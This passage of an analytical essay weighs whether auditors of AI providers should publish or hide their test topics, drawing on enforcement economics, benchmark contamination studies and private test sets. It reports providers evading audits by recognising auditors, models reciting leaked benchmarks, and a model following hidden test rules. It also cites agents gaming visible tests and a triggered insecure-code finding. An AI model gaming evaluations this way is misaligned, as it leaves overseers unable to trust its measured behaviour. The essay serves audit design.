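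The provider starts to learn the topics when the first questions arrive, however well the auditor hides its list, but secrecy still protects the answers the provider has already given. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assumed the worst case for the auditor, in which the audited platform receives all the questions at once, and noted that manipulation is harder when the questions come one by one. A provider that can't tell audit questions from ordinary ones has to answer each as it would answer a customer.

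Secrecy may not protect the next round, because the provider will have the list if it later identifies the audit in its records. Using the same 50 topics again would then be equivalent to announcing the draw, and the chance of detection would be zero. A list can also leak before the first question is asked, as when staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained their regulator's confidential inspection plans.

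The provider might also guess the topics in advance, since auditors tend to care about medicine, politics and security. Guessing doesn't help if the auditor draws 50 topics at random from 1,000 with equal chances, because any 20 degraded topics carry the same 64.5% risk that at least one is tested. But if the auditor takes 45 topics from 200 obvious choices and only 5 from the other 800, a provider that guesses the obvious choices and degrades 20 of the others faces a risk of about 12%. A hidden list chosen by judgement can therefore be almost as predictable as a published one, and most of the protection comes from the random draw.

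The most serious objection is that a provider that recognises the auditor can give full-quality answers to every question the auditor asks, without seeing the topic list. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn that platforms can easily identify auditors in practice. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that shows the auditor one model and then switches to another, and leaves open whether a practical defence exists.

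*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a partial remedy, a method that works with questions like those of ordinary users and needs only one answer to each, so a provider has less to notice. But the method is designed for models whose weights are public, which rules out a closed model like Fable.

The value of a hidden list shrinks in proportion to the chance that the provider identifies the auditor. In the example where 20 topics are degraded and degradation is recognised 80% of the time, the chance of detection falls from 56% to 28% if the provider has an even chance of identifying the auditor from the start. If the provider is certain to identify the auditor, the chance of detection is zero even with a secret list, so publishing the topics does not reduce it.

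## When announcing the topics deters more than hiding them

A secret draw is better than an announced one at detecting existing degradation. Deterrence means preventing degradation by making it not worth the risk to the provider. An auditor can detect degradation well without deterring any of it. For example, if an auditor publishes 50 findings a year but the penalties cost the provider less than it saves by degrading 1,000 topics, the provider will keep degrading them.

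### Lazear's speeding model

The economist Edward Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when schools should tell pupils what will be on an exam. He started from a problem with the same mathematics, which is whether the police should tell drivers where they are patrolling. The argument, which he later published in a journal as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), needs four quantities:

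- Z is the number of miles of road.
- G is the number of police officers, each of whom can watch one mile.
- V is what a driver gains by speeding on one mile.
- K is the fine for speeding on a mile that an officer is watching.

Suppose the police spread out at random and keep their locations secret. The chance that an officer is watching any given mile is G/Z, so a driver who speeds there faces an expected fine of KG/Z. Since all the miles look the same to the driver, secret patrols stop speeding everywhere if KG/Z exceeds V and nowhere if it is less than V.

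Now suppose the police announce their locations. On the G miles with an officer, a speeding driver is certain to pay the fine, so the driver obeys the limit as long as K exceeds V. On the other Z − G miles there is no risk, and the driver speeds. Announcing is better when

KG/Z < V < K

The fine deters a driver who is sure to pay it, but not one who probably won't have to.

Suppose an audit has Z = 1,000 topics and G = 50 tests. V is what the provider gains by degrading one topic until the next round, for example by using a cheaper model, and K is what it loses if the auditor finds degradation on that topic. Say K is 10V. Under a secret draw, each topic has a 1 in 20 chance of being tested, so the expected penalty for degrading it is only half the gain. The provider therefore degrades all 1,000 topics, gaining 1,000V and losing an expected 500V in penalties. If the auditor announces the draw,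 the provider still degrades 950 topics but leaves the 50 announced ones at full quality.

Hiding the topics deters more than announcing them once the penalty is more than 20 times the gain, because a 1 in 20 chance of the penalty is then enough to deter on all 1,000 topics. Running more tests can also make hiding the topics more effective. Lazear calculated that a police force with secret locations never needs more than VZ/K officers, which corresponds to 100 tests in the example instead of 50.

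He used the model to explain why teachers often give young children the exact ten words for Friday's spelling test but may tell graduate students only the subject area of an exam. Learning is hard for the children, so they would not study a word that had only a small chance of being on the test.

### Announcing the pool and hiding the draw

An auditor can also announce a pool of topics and secretly draw its 50 tests from that pool. If the pool has M topics, each has a G/M chance of being tested, and the expected penalty for degrading it is GK/M. That exceeds the gain V when M is smaller than GK/V, which is 500 in the example. With 499 topics in the pool, each has a 10.02% chance of being tested and the expected penalty is just over the gain, so the provider leaves all 499 alone and degrades the other 501. The same 50 tests protect about ten times as many topics as when the auditor announced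 the topics it had drawn.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain per topic | Topics protected by a secret draw from all 1,000 | By an announced draw of 50 | By the best announced pool with a hidden draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 99 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 499 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

The table assumes that the auditor never misses degradation on a topic it tests. If it recognises only 80% of cases, the best pool at a penalty of 10 shrinks from 499 topics to 399, and full secrecy needs a penalty of more than 25 times the gain.

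The pool of 499 is a calculation from the model, not a figure that Lazear gives, but it fits his own treatment of intermediate solutions. In his version, an exam has m questions on a syllabus of n items, and the teacher declares a share q of the items open to testing. The expected penalty for not learning an eligible item is Km/(qn), and setting that equal to V gives the same limit on the pool. Lazear then lets V vary between items and people. He writes S(X) for the harm that remains on an item when the expected penalty is X, so that the total harm is

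n [ q S(Km/(qn)) + (1 − q) S(0) ]

The teacher chooses the q that minimizes this. If a small penalty has little effect and a large one has a lot, it is best to concentrate the penalty by announcing the exact questions. If the first bit of penalty has most of the effect, it is best to leave the whole syllabus open to testing. When gains cluster around a middle value, the best choice can lie in between.

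In one of his examples, there are 100 items, 10 questions and a penalty of 0.5, and the effort of learning an item lies between 0 and 1. When most items take a lot of effort, his figures imply that students learn an average of 2.5 items if they know the questions and 0.25 if they don't. When most items take little effort, they learn 7.5 if they know the questions and 9.75 if they don't.

An auditor also risks making the pool too big. In the example with equal gains, a pool of 499 protects every topic in it, but a pool of 501 protects none. The auditor won't know the exact ratio of penalty to gain. If the auditor thinks the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15, a pool of 500 has a 50% chance of working and protects 250 topics on average. A pool of 375 has a 75% chance of working and protects 281 topics on average, more than any other size.

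### Catching more cheats or preventing more cheating

Lazear's tax example shows how an auditor could choose secrecy for the wrong reason. V is the tax due on one item of a tax return, K is the fine (including the unpaid tax, so K is larger than V), and G is the number of items per return that the authority can check. Suppose G is too small for secret checks to deter cheating. If the authority keeps its choice secret, taxpayers cheat on every item, and the authority collects GK in fines. If it announces the items, taxpayers report those honestly and pay GV in tax, but they cheat on the rest and never pay a fine. Secrecy brings in more money even though it prevents no cheating.

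Lazear considered whether this amounts to entrapment. He thought it did only in hindsight, since taxpayers know the odds and the fine when they decide to cheat.

An AI auditor faces the same choice between visible success and actual protection. In the example, the secret draw produces 50 findings and penalties worth 500V, while the announced pool produces clean reports and protects 499 topics. Funders who judge an auditor by its findings would prefer the secret draw, even though users get worse answers.

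Lazear's driver pays the fine and keeps speeding, but an audit finding can have consequences beyond the penalty. If an auditor found degradation on all 50 topics it drew at random, readers would infer that the provider had degraded nearly everything, and customers might leave or a regulator might step in. The total penalty would then be much more than 10 times the gain per topic, and a secret draw might deter degradation after all. The argument for announcing the topics is strongest where a finding has only modest consequences.

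### One penalty for being caught at all

Speeding drivers pay a fine for each offence, but a provider's main loss may be its reputation, which it can't lose again for each additional topic. So suppose the provider faces a single penalty of 500V if the auditor finds any degradation, however many topics are involved.

With a secret draw of 50 from all 1,000 topics, a provider that degrades 20 gains 20V but has a 64.5% chance, as calculated earlier, of losing 500V, so on average it loses much more than it gains. A provider that degrades all 1,000 is certain to lose 500V but gains 1,000V. The chance of detection rises steeply over the first few dozen degraded topics and then levels off, so a provider that cheats does best by degrading every topic. To deter it, the single penalty must exceed 1,000V.

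Announcing a pool works here too. The provider can safely degrade everything outside the pool, but it will leave the pool alone if degrading all of it would gain less than the penalty, so the pool can again hold up to 499 topics. The number of tests no longer matters if they are perfectly reliable. Even one such test would protect the same pool, because degrading half the pool would carry a 50% chance of losing 500V for a gain of about 250V. In practice, more tests still help because any one test can fail to detect degradation.

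These results assume that the provider gains from degrading every topic. If it wanted to degrade only 20, the secret draw would deter it, because its expected loss would be 322V and its gain 20V. If a published pool left out those 20, the provider would know it could degrade them safely. Secrecy is therefore better against a provider with a narrow aim and a lot to lose, and an announced pool is better against one that wants to save money on every topic. With separate penalties of 10V per topic, a secret draw would deter neither provider.

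### When the provider values some topics more

The provider probably doesn't gain equally from degrading every topic. Suppose the penalty is again 10 units for each topic separately, and the provider would gain 5 units from degrading each of its 20 favourite topics and 0.4 from each of the other 980. A secret draw with equal chances imposes an expected penalty of 0.5 units on every topic. This is enough to protect the other 980 topics, but the provider still gains by degrading its 20 favourites and does so.

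If the auditor announces a draw that includes all 20 favourites, it protects those and 30 others but leaves the remaining 950 unprotected. It can protect all 1,000 topics by publishing unequal chances of a test instead. Giving each favourite a 50.5% chance uses 10.1 tests on average. The other 39.9 tests give each remaining topic a 4.07% chance, for an expected penalty of 0.407.

In general, a topic is safe when its chance of being tested, multiplied by K, exceeds the provider's gain on it. These chances must add up to the number of tests, G. An auditor can therefore protect any set of topics whose gains total less than GK, provided no single gain is as large as K. In this example GK is 500 units and the gains total 492. In the earlier example the gains totalled twice GK, so the auditor could protect only half the topics. Lazear suggested giving each item its own chance of detection, and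 pointed out that police might reasonably favour congested roads, where accidents do more harm.

The auditor has to guess which topics the provider values, and a wrong guess can leave those topics unprotected. No choice of topics can deter degradation when the provider's gain exceeds the penalty. If the provider gains 15 units on a topic and the penalty is 10, it will degrade that topic even if the auditor announces a test. This could easily happen if the provider saw a restriction as essential to its competitive position or to preventing a catastrophe. Users can still learn about the degradation from the audit, but deterring it would take a larger penalty.

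### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Uneven enforcement can deter more crime than even enforcement, even when the groups are alike. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2004) gives the example of auditing more tax returns in one region than another, although people in both cheat equally often. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) illustrates a similar idea with eye colour. Half of a town's 100 residents never commit crimes, and the other half do unless they are certain the police will catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. If they announce they will check every brown-eyed person, and half of each type has brown eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed potential criminals offend.

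In Eeckhout and colleagues' general model, the police never need more than two levels of enforcement, and sometimes one is enough. They criticised Lazear for setting the lower level to zero. Some people will stop offending at a small risk, so promising the rest of the population no checks is usually wasteful. For an auditor, this supports reserving a few tests for topics outside the announced pool. Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, study the same problem more broadly, treating announcements as messages an enforcer can use to improve deterrence across many locations.

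Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders used something close to an announced pool with a hidden draw. They announced that they would check speeds on a particular 30 to 40 km section of motorway within a six-hour period, but they hid the radar machine and did not say which direction it would face or how long they would use it. Eeckhout and colleagues estimated from the records for 2000 to 2003 that a driver had about a 20 to 24% chance of passing an active radar on an announced section, compared with 1 or 2% otherwise.

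Announcements reduced speeding by 5 to 15.5% on one main motorway and by 8 to 18.7% on the other, depending on the statistical model. The estimates for a shorter road were 1.9 to 8.6%. These are modest effects for a more than tenfold increase in risk. Only about 3 to 5% of drivers were speeding fast enough for a ticket without announcements, and most of them kept doing so when there were announcements.

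When the police got a bigger budget, they did what the model recommends. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets they issued rose from 33,951 to 78,136, and the number of announced checks rose from 66 to 337. On one motorway for which the researchers plotted the yearly odds, a driver's chance of passing the radar during an announced check stayed at roughly one in four. Similarly, an auditor whose budget doubled should double the pool of topics and leave each topic's chance of being tested unchanged.

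The study compares announced and unannounced periods, so it shows that announcements deter speeding where they apply, but not how much drivers would have sped if the police had kept every check secret.

The theory also requires that offenders can't easily move from the heavily policed group to the other one. Belgian drivers could avoid an announced check only by taking slow country roads with traffic lights, but a provider could move its degradation to other topics by changing a classifier. If it wants to save a fixed amount of money and could do so by degrading any 300 topics, an announced pool of 499 leaves it 501 others to choose from. The auditor would then protect the pool without reducing the total amount of degradation.

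*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their drunk-driving checkpoint at the single best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The researchers found clear evidence that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and adapted. A provider that can switch topics easily is probably more like these drivers than like the ones on the Belgian motorways.

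### Uncertainty as a deterrent

In Lazear's model, a 5% chance of losing 10V is no worse than a certain loss of 0.5V, but someone who dislikes risk would find the 5% chance worse. If a provider's executives feared that chance as much as a certain loss of 1.1V, a secret draw would protect all 1,000 topics in the first example.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who dislikes risk and has two tasks. The worker knows which task is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, at least one type of worker will neglect a task completely. The researchers proved that this happens even if the employer offers a menu of pay schemes. The employer can instead announce that it will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays more. The worker will then put effort into both.

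Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. A modern example of the problem is the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools. *U.S. News* published the ranking's weights, and some schools responded by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

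Workers demand higher pay for taking on the risk that hidden weights create. In the model, publishing the weights is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier or doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer doesn't particularly need both tasks done well. Hiding them is clearly better in some other cases, for example when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately.

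An auditor usually wants good quality on every topic, and the provider knows more than the auditor about where quality is easy to cut. It is less clear that a large company minds risk. It may treat occasional penalties as an ordinary cost, in which case the coin toss adds little and Lazear's arithmetic is a fair guide. A company with one main product and an upcoming share sale might be far more cautious.

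### Fear of failing an unknown test

Caution can also do harm, because an honest company may give up something useful to avoid failing a test it can't predict. Leitner and Williams studied this problem in bank regulation in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), before the Federal Reserve decided to publish the models it uses to estimate how banks would fare in a crisis.

In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. A bank with the safe asset always passes. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark, and otherwise has to sell the asset and bear a cost c. If the bank would gain u from a pass and thinks its chance of passing is p, it buys the risky asset when

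p u ≥ (1 − p) c

If failing costs four times as much as the asset would earn, the bank needs to be at least 80% confident.

If a bank knows the regulator's estimate in advance, it buys any asset that will pass, including those it knows to be bad. Keeping the estimate secret deters the bank from buying most bad assets, but may also deter it from buying some that would have been good for society. Leitner and Williams proved that secrecy is still better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, because an easier test removes the excessive caution. Disclosure can be better if the pass mark is fixed, or if the same mark must apply to very different banks. Sometimes the best policy is to reveal only whether the estimate is above a certain level.

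A legitimate safety restriction can put an AI provider in a similar position. Suppose a provider sends requests about dangerous pathogens to a weaker model and notifies the user. Its classifier will sometimes flag harmless biology questions too, and an auditor may see only that the provider's biology answers are worse. If the provider doesn't know how the auditor will treat that gap, and an accusation of covert degradation would be damaging, it might narrow or drop the restriction. Its biology answers would then do better in the audit, but the public would lose a safeguard.

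Making the test easier only partly solves the problem, because an auditor that ignores larger gaps will frighten fewer honest providers but also let dishonest ones degrade their answers more. A single threshold also may not suit every provider. A company that makes a chatbot for children needs broader restrictions than one that sells a coding assistant, and in Leitner and Williams's theory this kind of variation can make disclosure the better choice.

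However, their regulator hides how it judges a bank, which is like an auditor hiding its scoring rule rather than the topics it draws. The auditor could publish a rule that restrictions with a notice to the user don't count as covert degradation, and still keep the topics secret. A provider that follows the rule would have much less to fear from any topic the auditor draws. The rule would have to specify what counts as notice, including whether a passage in a system card, like the one about Fable's silent safeguard, is enough.

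## What leaked benchmarks and private test sets show

In the economic models, a provider either knows that the auditor will test a topic or doesn't. Developers preparing for a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models, may have the questions themselves, may have practised the same type of task on other questions, or may know only the subject. A published topic list reveals only the subject, so evidence from leaked questions doesn't apply directly to audits.

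### Having seen the questions

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, often with the answers, end up in a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating a small open model. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus the full contents of the six benchmarks, repeated three times, and averaged 53.3%. The gain varied by benchmark, with the score rising from 21.7% to 40% on one mathematics contest and not changing on another. A third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of clean training raised the average more than contamination did.

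Outsiders can rarely see a company's training data, so they check for leaked test questions by looking for a drop in score on new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched them to the old ones in number of steps and size of answer.

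Most of the work went into showing that the new problems were no harder than the old ones from GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group, given 15 minutes, solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

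The worst-affected models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8k's. Almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models dropped. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems tended to drop further, though the relationship was moderate (a squared Spearman correlation of 0.36). The leading models of 2024 hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues thought this was more likely because a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones than because the developers had kept the training data cleaner. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

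Contamination has since become much more blatant in some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have only been through pretraining, from Chinese companies. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. If it then produced other questions from the same test, word for word and with the official answers, they counted those questions as leaked. None of that text was in the input, so the model had almost certainly learned it in training.

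Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including a typo in the original, and 80% of GSM8k. DeepSeek's model wrote out 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8k. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is deliberately harsh. It cuts ERNIE's GSM8k score from 91% to 17%, but a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it, and the GSM1k results suggest that many models can.

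A hidden scoring rule can leak as well. Terminal-Bench is a set of jobs that an AI agent carries out by typing commands, and hidden tests check the result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication on 63 of these jobs. On nine of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests that its instructions didn't contain. Its predecessor did so on one. One job asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, though the instructions hadn't mentioned any. Choir ranges are fairly standard, so the model could have guessed them. An earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the same paper describes, is harder to explain as a guess. They edited a job so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the rule.

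Leaks can eventually make a benchmark useless even to the company that published it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, in August 2024. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by February 2026, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or the wording for some tasks. OpenAI also found that some of the tests were faulty, and it stopped using the benchmark.

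### Having practised the type of task

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions similar to those in the test, even without using the test questions themselves. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the size of this effect. They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. From about that date, developers began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining in their technical reports.

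Newer models might also be better because their developers used more computing power. To separate the two, the researchers fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is the computing power used to pretrain it. Accuracy stays at r, the accuracy of random guessing, until log C passes the threshold cₑ, and then rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. So θ is the average difference in accuracy between newer and older models pretrained with the same computing power.

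Newer models led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8k. The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics examples. After that, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave this training to only some of the older models, those models led the other older models by 8.6 and 22.3 points, close to the newer models' original leads.

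Memorised questions probably don't explain the MMLU result. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no lead when the researchers used the usual scoring method, which checks which of several possible endings the model assigns the highest probability. A lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, apparently because the newer models had become better at that format.

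Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this practice as malpractice, and it may well make a model more useful, but the improvement can be narrow. A benchmark called MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test and changes the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68%. The paper attributes these drops to overfitting to familiar tasks. That may be right, but it reports no check, like GSM1k's timed human trials, that the altered tasks were equally hard.

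### Knowing only the subject

The clearest evidence on the effect of knowing a test's topics comes from schools. Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, analysed pupils' results on individual questions in three US states' tests. Each state lists the skills pupils should learn, called standards, but its test can cover only some of them. Year after year, the tests covered some standards and omitted others. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests.

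Jennings and Bearak concluded that teachers had probably concentrated on the skills they expected to be tested. Teachers could guess these skills from past tests, without a leaked paper. The study is observational, so it is hard to rule out that the often-tested standards were also easier to learn.

Knowing the subject helps a developer chasing a high score much less than having the questions, because the developer still has to make the model better at that subject, just as a teacher who knows what an exam covers still has to teach it. A provider that covertly degrades its answers already has a model that answers well and only needs to know when to use it. The benchmark evidence can therefore be misleading about audits. The GSM1k results suggest that the strongest models gain little from leaked questions, but a list of topics could give a degrading provider with a very strong model everything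 it needs. For the same reason, hiding only the questions, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, protects a benchmark better than it would protect an audit.

### How private test sets work and fail

Curators usually guard against contamination with a private test set. They write the questions, run the models on them and publish only the scores. Many curators keep part of a test private and publish the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the prompts, grading instructions and weights for the company's ranking of AI models. One of the ranking's nine tests has a public sample set, and another uses 657 office tasks that the company keeps private.

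Since October 2026, private questions or hidden answers have made up 60% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version and 12 points behind in the new one. IT之家 took this as a sign that private questions had reduced the score inflation caused by public ones. That may be right, but Artificial Analysis also gave much more weight to long practical tasks in the same update, and open models may be worse at those.

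A test stays private only as long as nobody outside sees the questions, and testing a hosted model means sending them to its provider. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which publishes the ARC-AGI visual reasoning puzzles, handles this with separate sets. Anyone can download the public set. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, so the companies' servers receive those puzzles. The fully private set is for a contest where entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them offline. Companies don't hand over their best models, so the questions in an audit of a hosted model can be semi-private at best.

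Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to providers too. They believed that providers don't usually train on such requests, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that a test can also leak into training less directly, such as when a developer trains one model on the answers of another that was already trained on the test.

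Repeated use of a hidden test leaks information even if nobody sees a question, because developers can learn from the scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this among the ways a test can reach a model. Suppose a hidden test has 100 questions and an entrant's program can solve half of such questions in general. Its score will typically land within about 5 points of 50%. If the entrant submits 100 equally good variants whose scores vary independently and keeps the best, that variant will score about 62 or 63%, which overstates its ability by about 12 points. ARC Prize had reason to worry about this, because the original fully private set had only 100 puzzles and the organisers of several contests reused it, sending entrants thousands of scores.

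A private test also depends on the curator's honesty. This became an issue with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept mostly private. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, after it emerged that some contributors hadn't known about the funding, Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch would keep a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

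Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That doesn't settle the matter, because the model and the selection of problems both differed from those in OpenAI's own test. More recent results are reassuring about the benchmark itself. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had scored close to 90% on the hardest problems. If Anthropic had no access to the problems, a high score evidently doesn't require it.

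Outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. Mistakes are common. When Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each of their 2,108 draft problems, the two answers disagreed on about a third. They threw those problems out, but readers have to take their word for it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that a ranking should come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaks, any unstated requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. A curator could publish most of that without releasing the questions.

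### Comparing announced topics with hidden ones

A model does better on announced topics than on hidden ones if its developer games the test by raising scores on material it knows is included, or if its provider lowers quality on topics it thinks nobody will test. An auditor can look for that gap by publishing half of the topics it draws, hiding the other half and comparing the results.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to catch AI agents that write programs to pass the tests instead of doing what the user wanted. The agent can see tests that check each feature of the program separately, while hidden tests check the same features in combination. An agent that has gamed the visible tests should do worse on the hidden ones. But combining features is probably harder anyway, so gaming may not explain the whole gap, and an auditor has to avoid the same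 problem.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 topics at random, then randomly picks 50 to announce. The model averages 82% on the announced topics and 74% on the hidden ones. Topic scores within each half have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far it would typically stray by chance, is

√(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 points

The 8-point gap is four standard errors. If announcing the topics had made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance in about one in 16,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points.

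The comparison works best for detecting widespread degradation. If the provider has degraded 20 of 1,000 topics by 20 points each, the hidden half will contain one of them on average, and its mean score will fall by only 0.4 points. A 20-point degradation would have to affect 40% of the hidden topics to produce an 8-point gap. An auditor looking for degradation in only a few topics should examine the hidden topics one by one, as it would without an announced half.

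Announcing half the draw also leaves fewer secret topics for detecting degradation. If the auditor keeps all 100 topics secret, it has an 88% chance of drawing at least one of 20 degraded topics. If it announces 50 and the provider degrades 20 topics outside those, the chance that the hidden 50 include at least one is 66%. In return, the auditor learns whether announcing topics changes the provider's behaviour, which it can't learn from a fully secret audit.

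### Harder topics and innocent gaps

Random assignment matters because the hidden topics could otherwise be harder. If the auditor announced medicine and tax law and hid medieval Hungarian coinage, even a model that had not been specially prepared for the announced topics would probably score lower on the hidden one. Even with random assignment, one half can turn out harder by luck. The standard error allows for that, but the auditor can measure it by putting the same questions to reference models, then subtract their gap from the audited model's. If the reference models score 3 points lower on the hidden half, 5 of the 8 points remain unexplained.

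Reference models also make the measurement more precise, because models tend to score low on the same topics. If subtracting the references' score on each topic lowers the standard deviation from 10 points to 5, the standard error falls from 2 points to 1. Zhang and colleagues used their two older models as references for a similar reason, to check that the new problems were no harder than the old.

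The reference models must be unaffected by the announcement, but rival companies can read the list too. If they all train their models on the announced topics, the gap for those models will also grow, and the auditor will subtract too much. Models whose weights the auditor downloaded before publishing the list avoid this problem. But they may be weaker than the audited model, and a weaker model can lose more points than a stronger one when the questions get harder.

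Reference models can also help show whether a gap comes from higher scores on announced topics or lower scores on hidden ones. The table assumes the auditor has reference models of about the same general ability as the audited model, which scored 82% on announced topics and 74% on hidden ones.

| References on announced topics | References on hidden topics | Likely explanation of the 8-point gap |
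|---|---|---|
| 82% | 74% | The hidden topics are harder |
| 74% | 74% | The provider improved its model on the announced topics |
| 82% | 82% | The provider's model is unusually weak on the hidden topics |

Only the last row fits covert degradation, and real results will often fall between the rows. The middle row is the expected result for a provider that read the list and trained its model for those topics, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found developers doing for MMLU. Its users have lost nothing on the hidden topics. An auditor that reported only the gap would be accusing this provider of the same thing as a provider that had secretly sent half its customers' questions to a cheaper model.

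Even the last row doesn't prove intent, since the hidden topics may include some that a disclosed safeguard covers or that the model is bad at. Random assignment makes it unlikely that such topics would be concentrated in the hidden half, but with 50 topics in each half, a few very low scores can still shift the average.

Timing can strengthen the case. Suppose the auditor secretly tests all 100 topics, finds no difference in scores between two halves, and then announces one of them. If scores on the announced topics rise by 8 points the next day, the provider is more likely to have changed how it routes requests than to have retrained the model, which usually takes longer. The provider could still say that it was already about to release an improvement. Settling the question would require the provider's routing rules or internal messages, which an auditor who can only send questions to the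 model does not have.

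## The argument for publishing the topics

Auditors make mistakes, and some have reasons to favour or harm the companies they test, but the case for secrecy is based only on the risk that the provider might cheat. The four separate arguments for disclosure each require the auditor to reveal something different.

| Claim | What the auditor must disclose | Is disclosure after the test enough? |
|---|---|---|
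| Others can repeat the audit | Draw, test questions, scoring rule, model version | Yes, but the provider may have changed the model by then |
| The provider can contest the findings | The questions, answers and grades behind each finding, and the number of topics tested | Yes, if the provider sees them before the report comes out |
| The public can see what the audit left out | Universe, pool and draw | Yes, though publishing the universe earlier lets people suggest missing topics |
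| Outsiders can check the auditor for bias, capture or selective reporting | Selection method, weights, full draw, and the result on every topic | Only if outsiders can verify that the auditor fixed the list before testing |

### What each claim assumes

Repeating an audit is worthwhile if the original might be wrong and a second tester would probably notice the error. To repeat it, the second tester needs the original questions. One of gersonkroiz's attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's DeepSeek-R1 finding was mostly inconclusive because it used tasks on which the model usually wrote insecure code even without a trigger.

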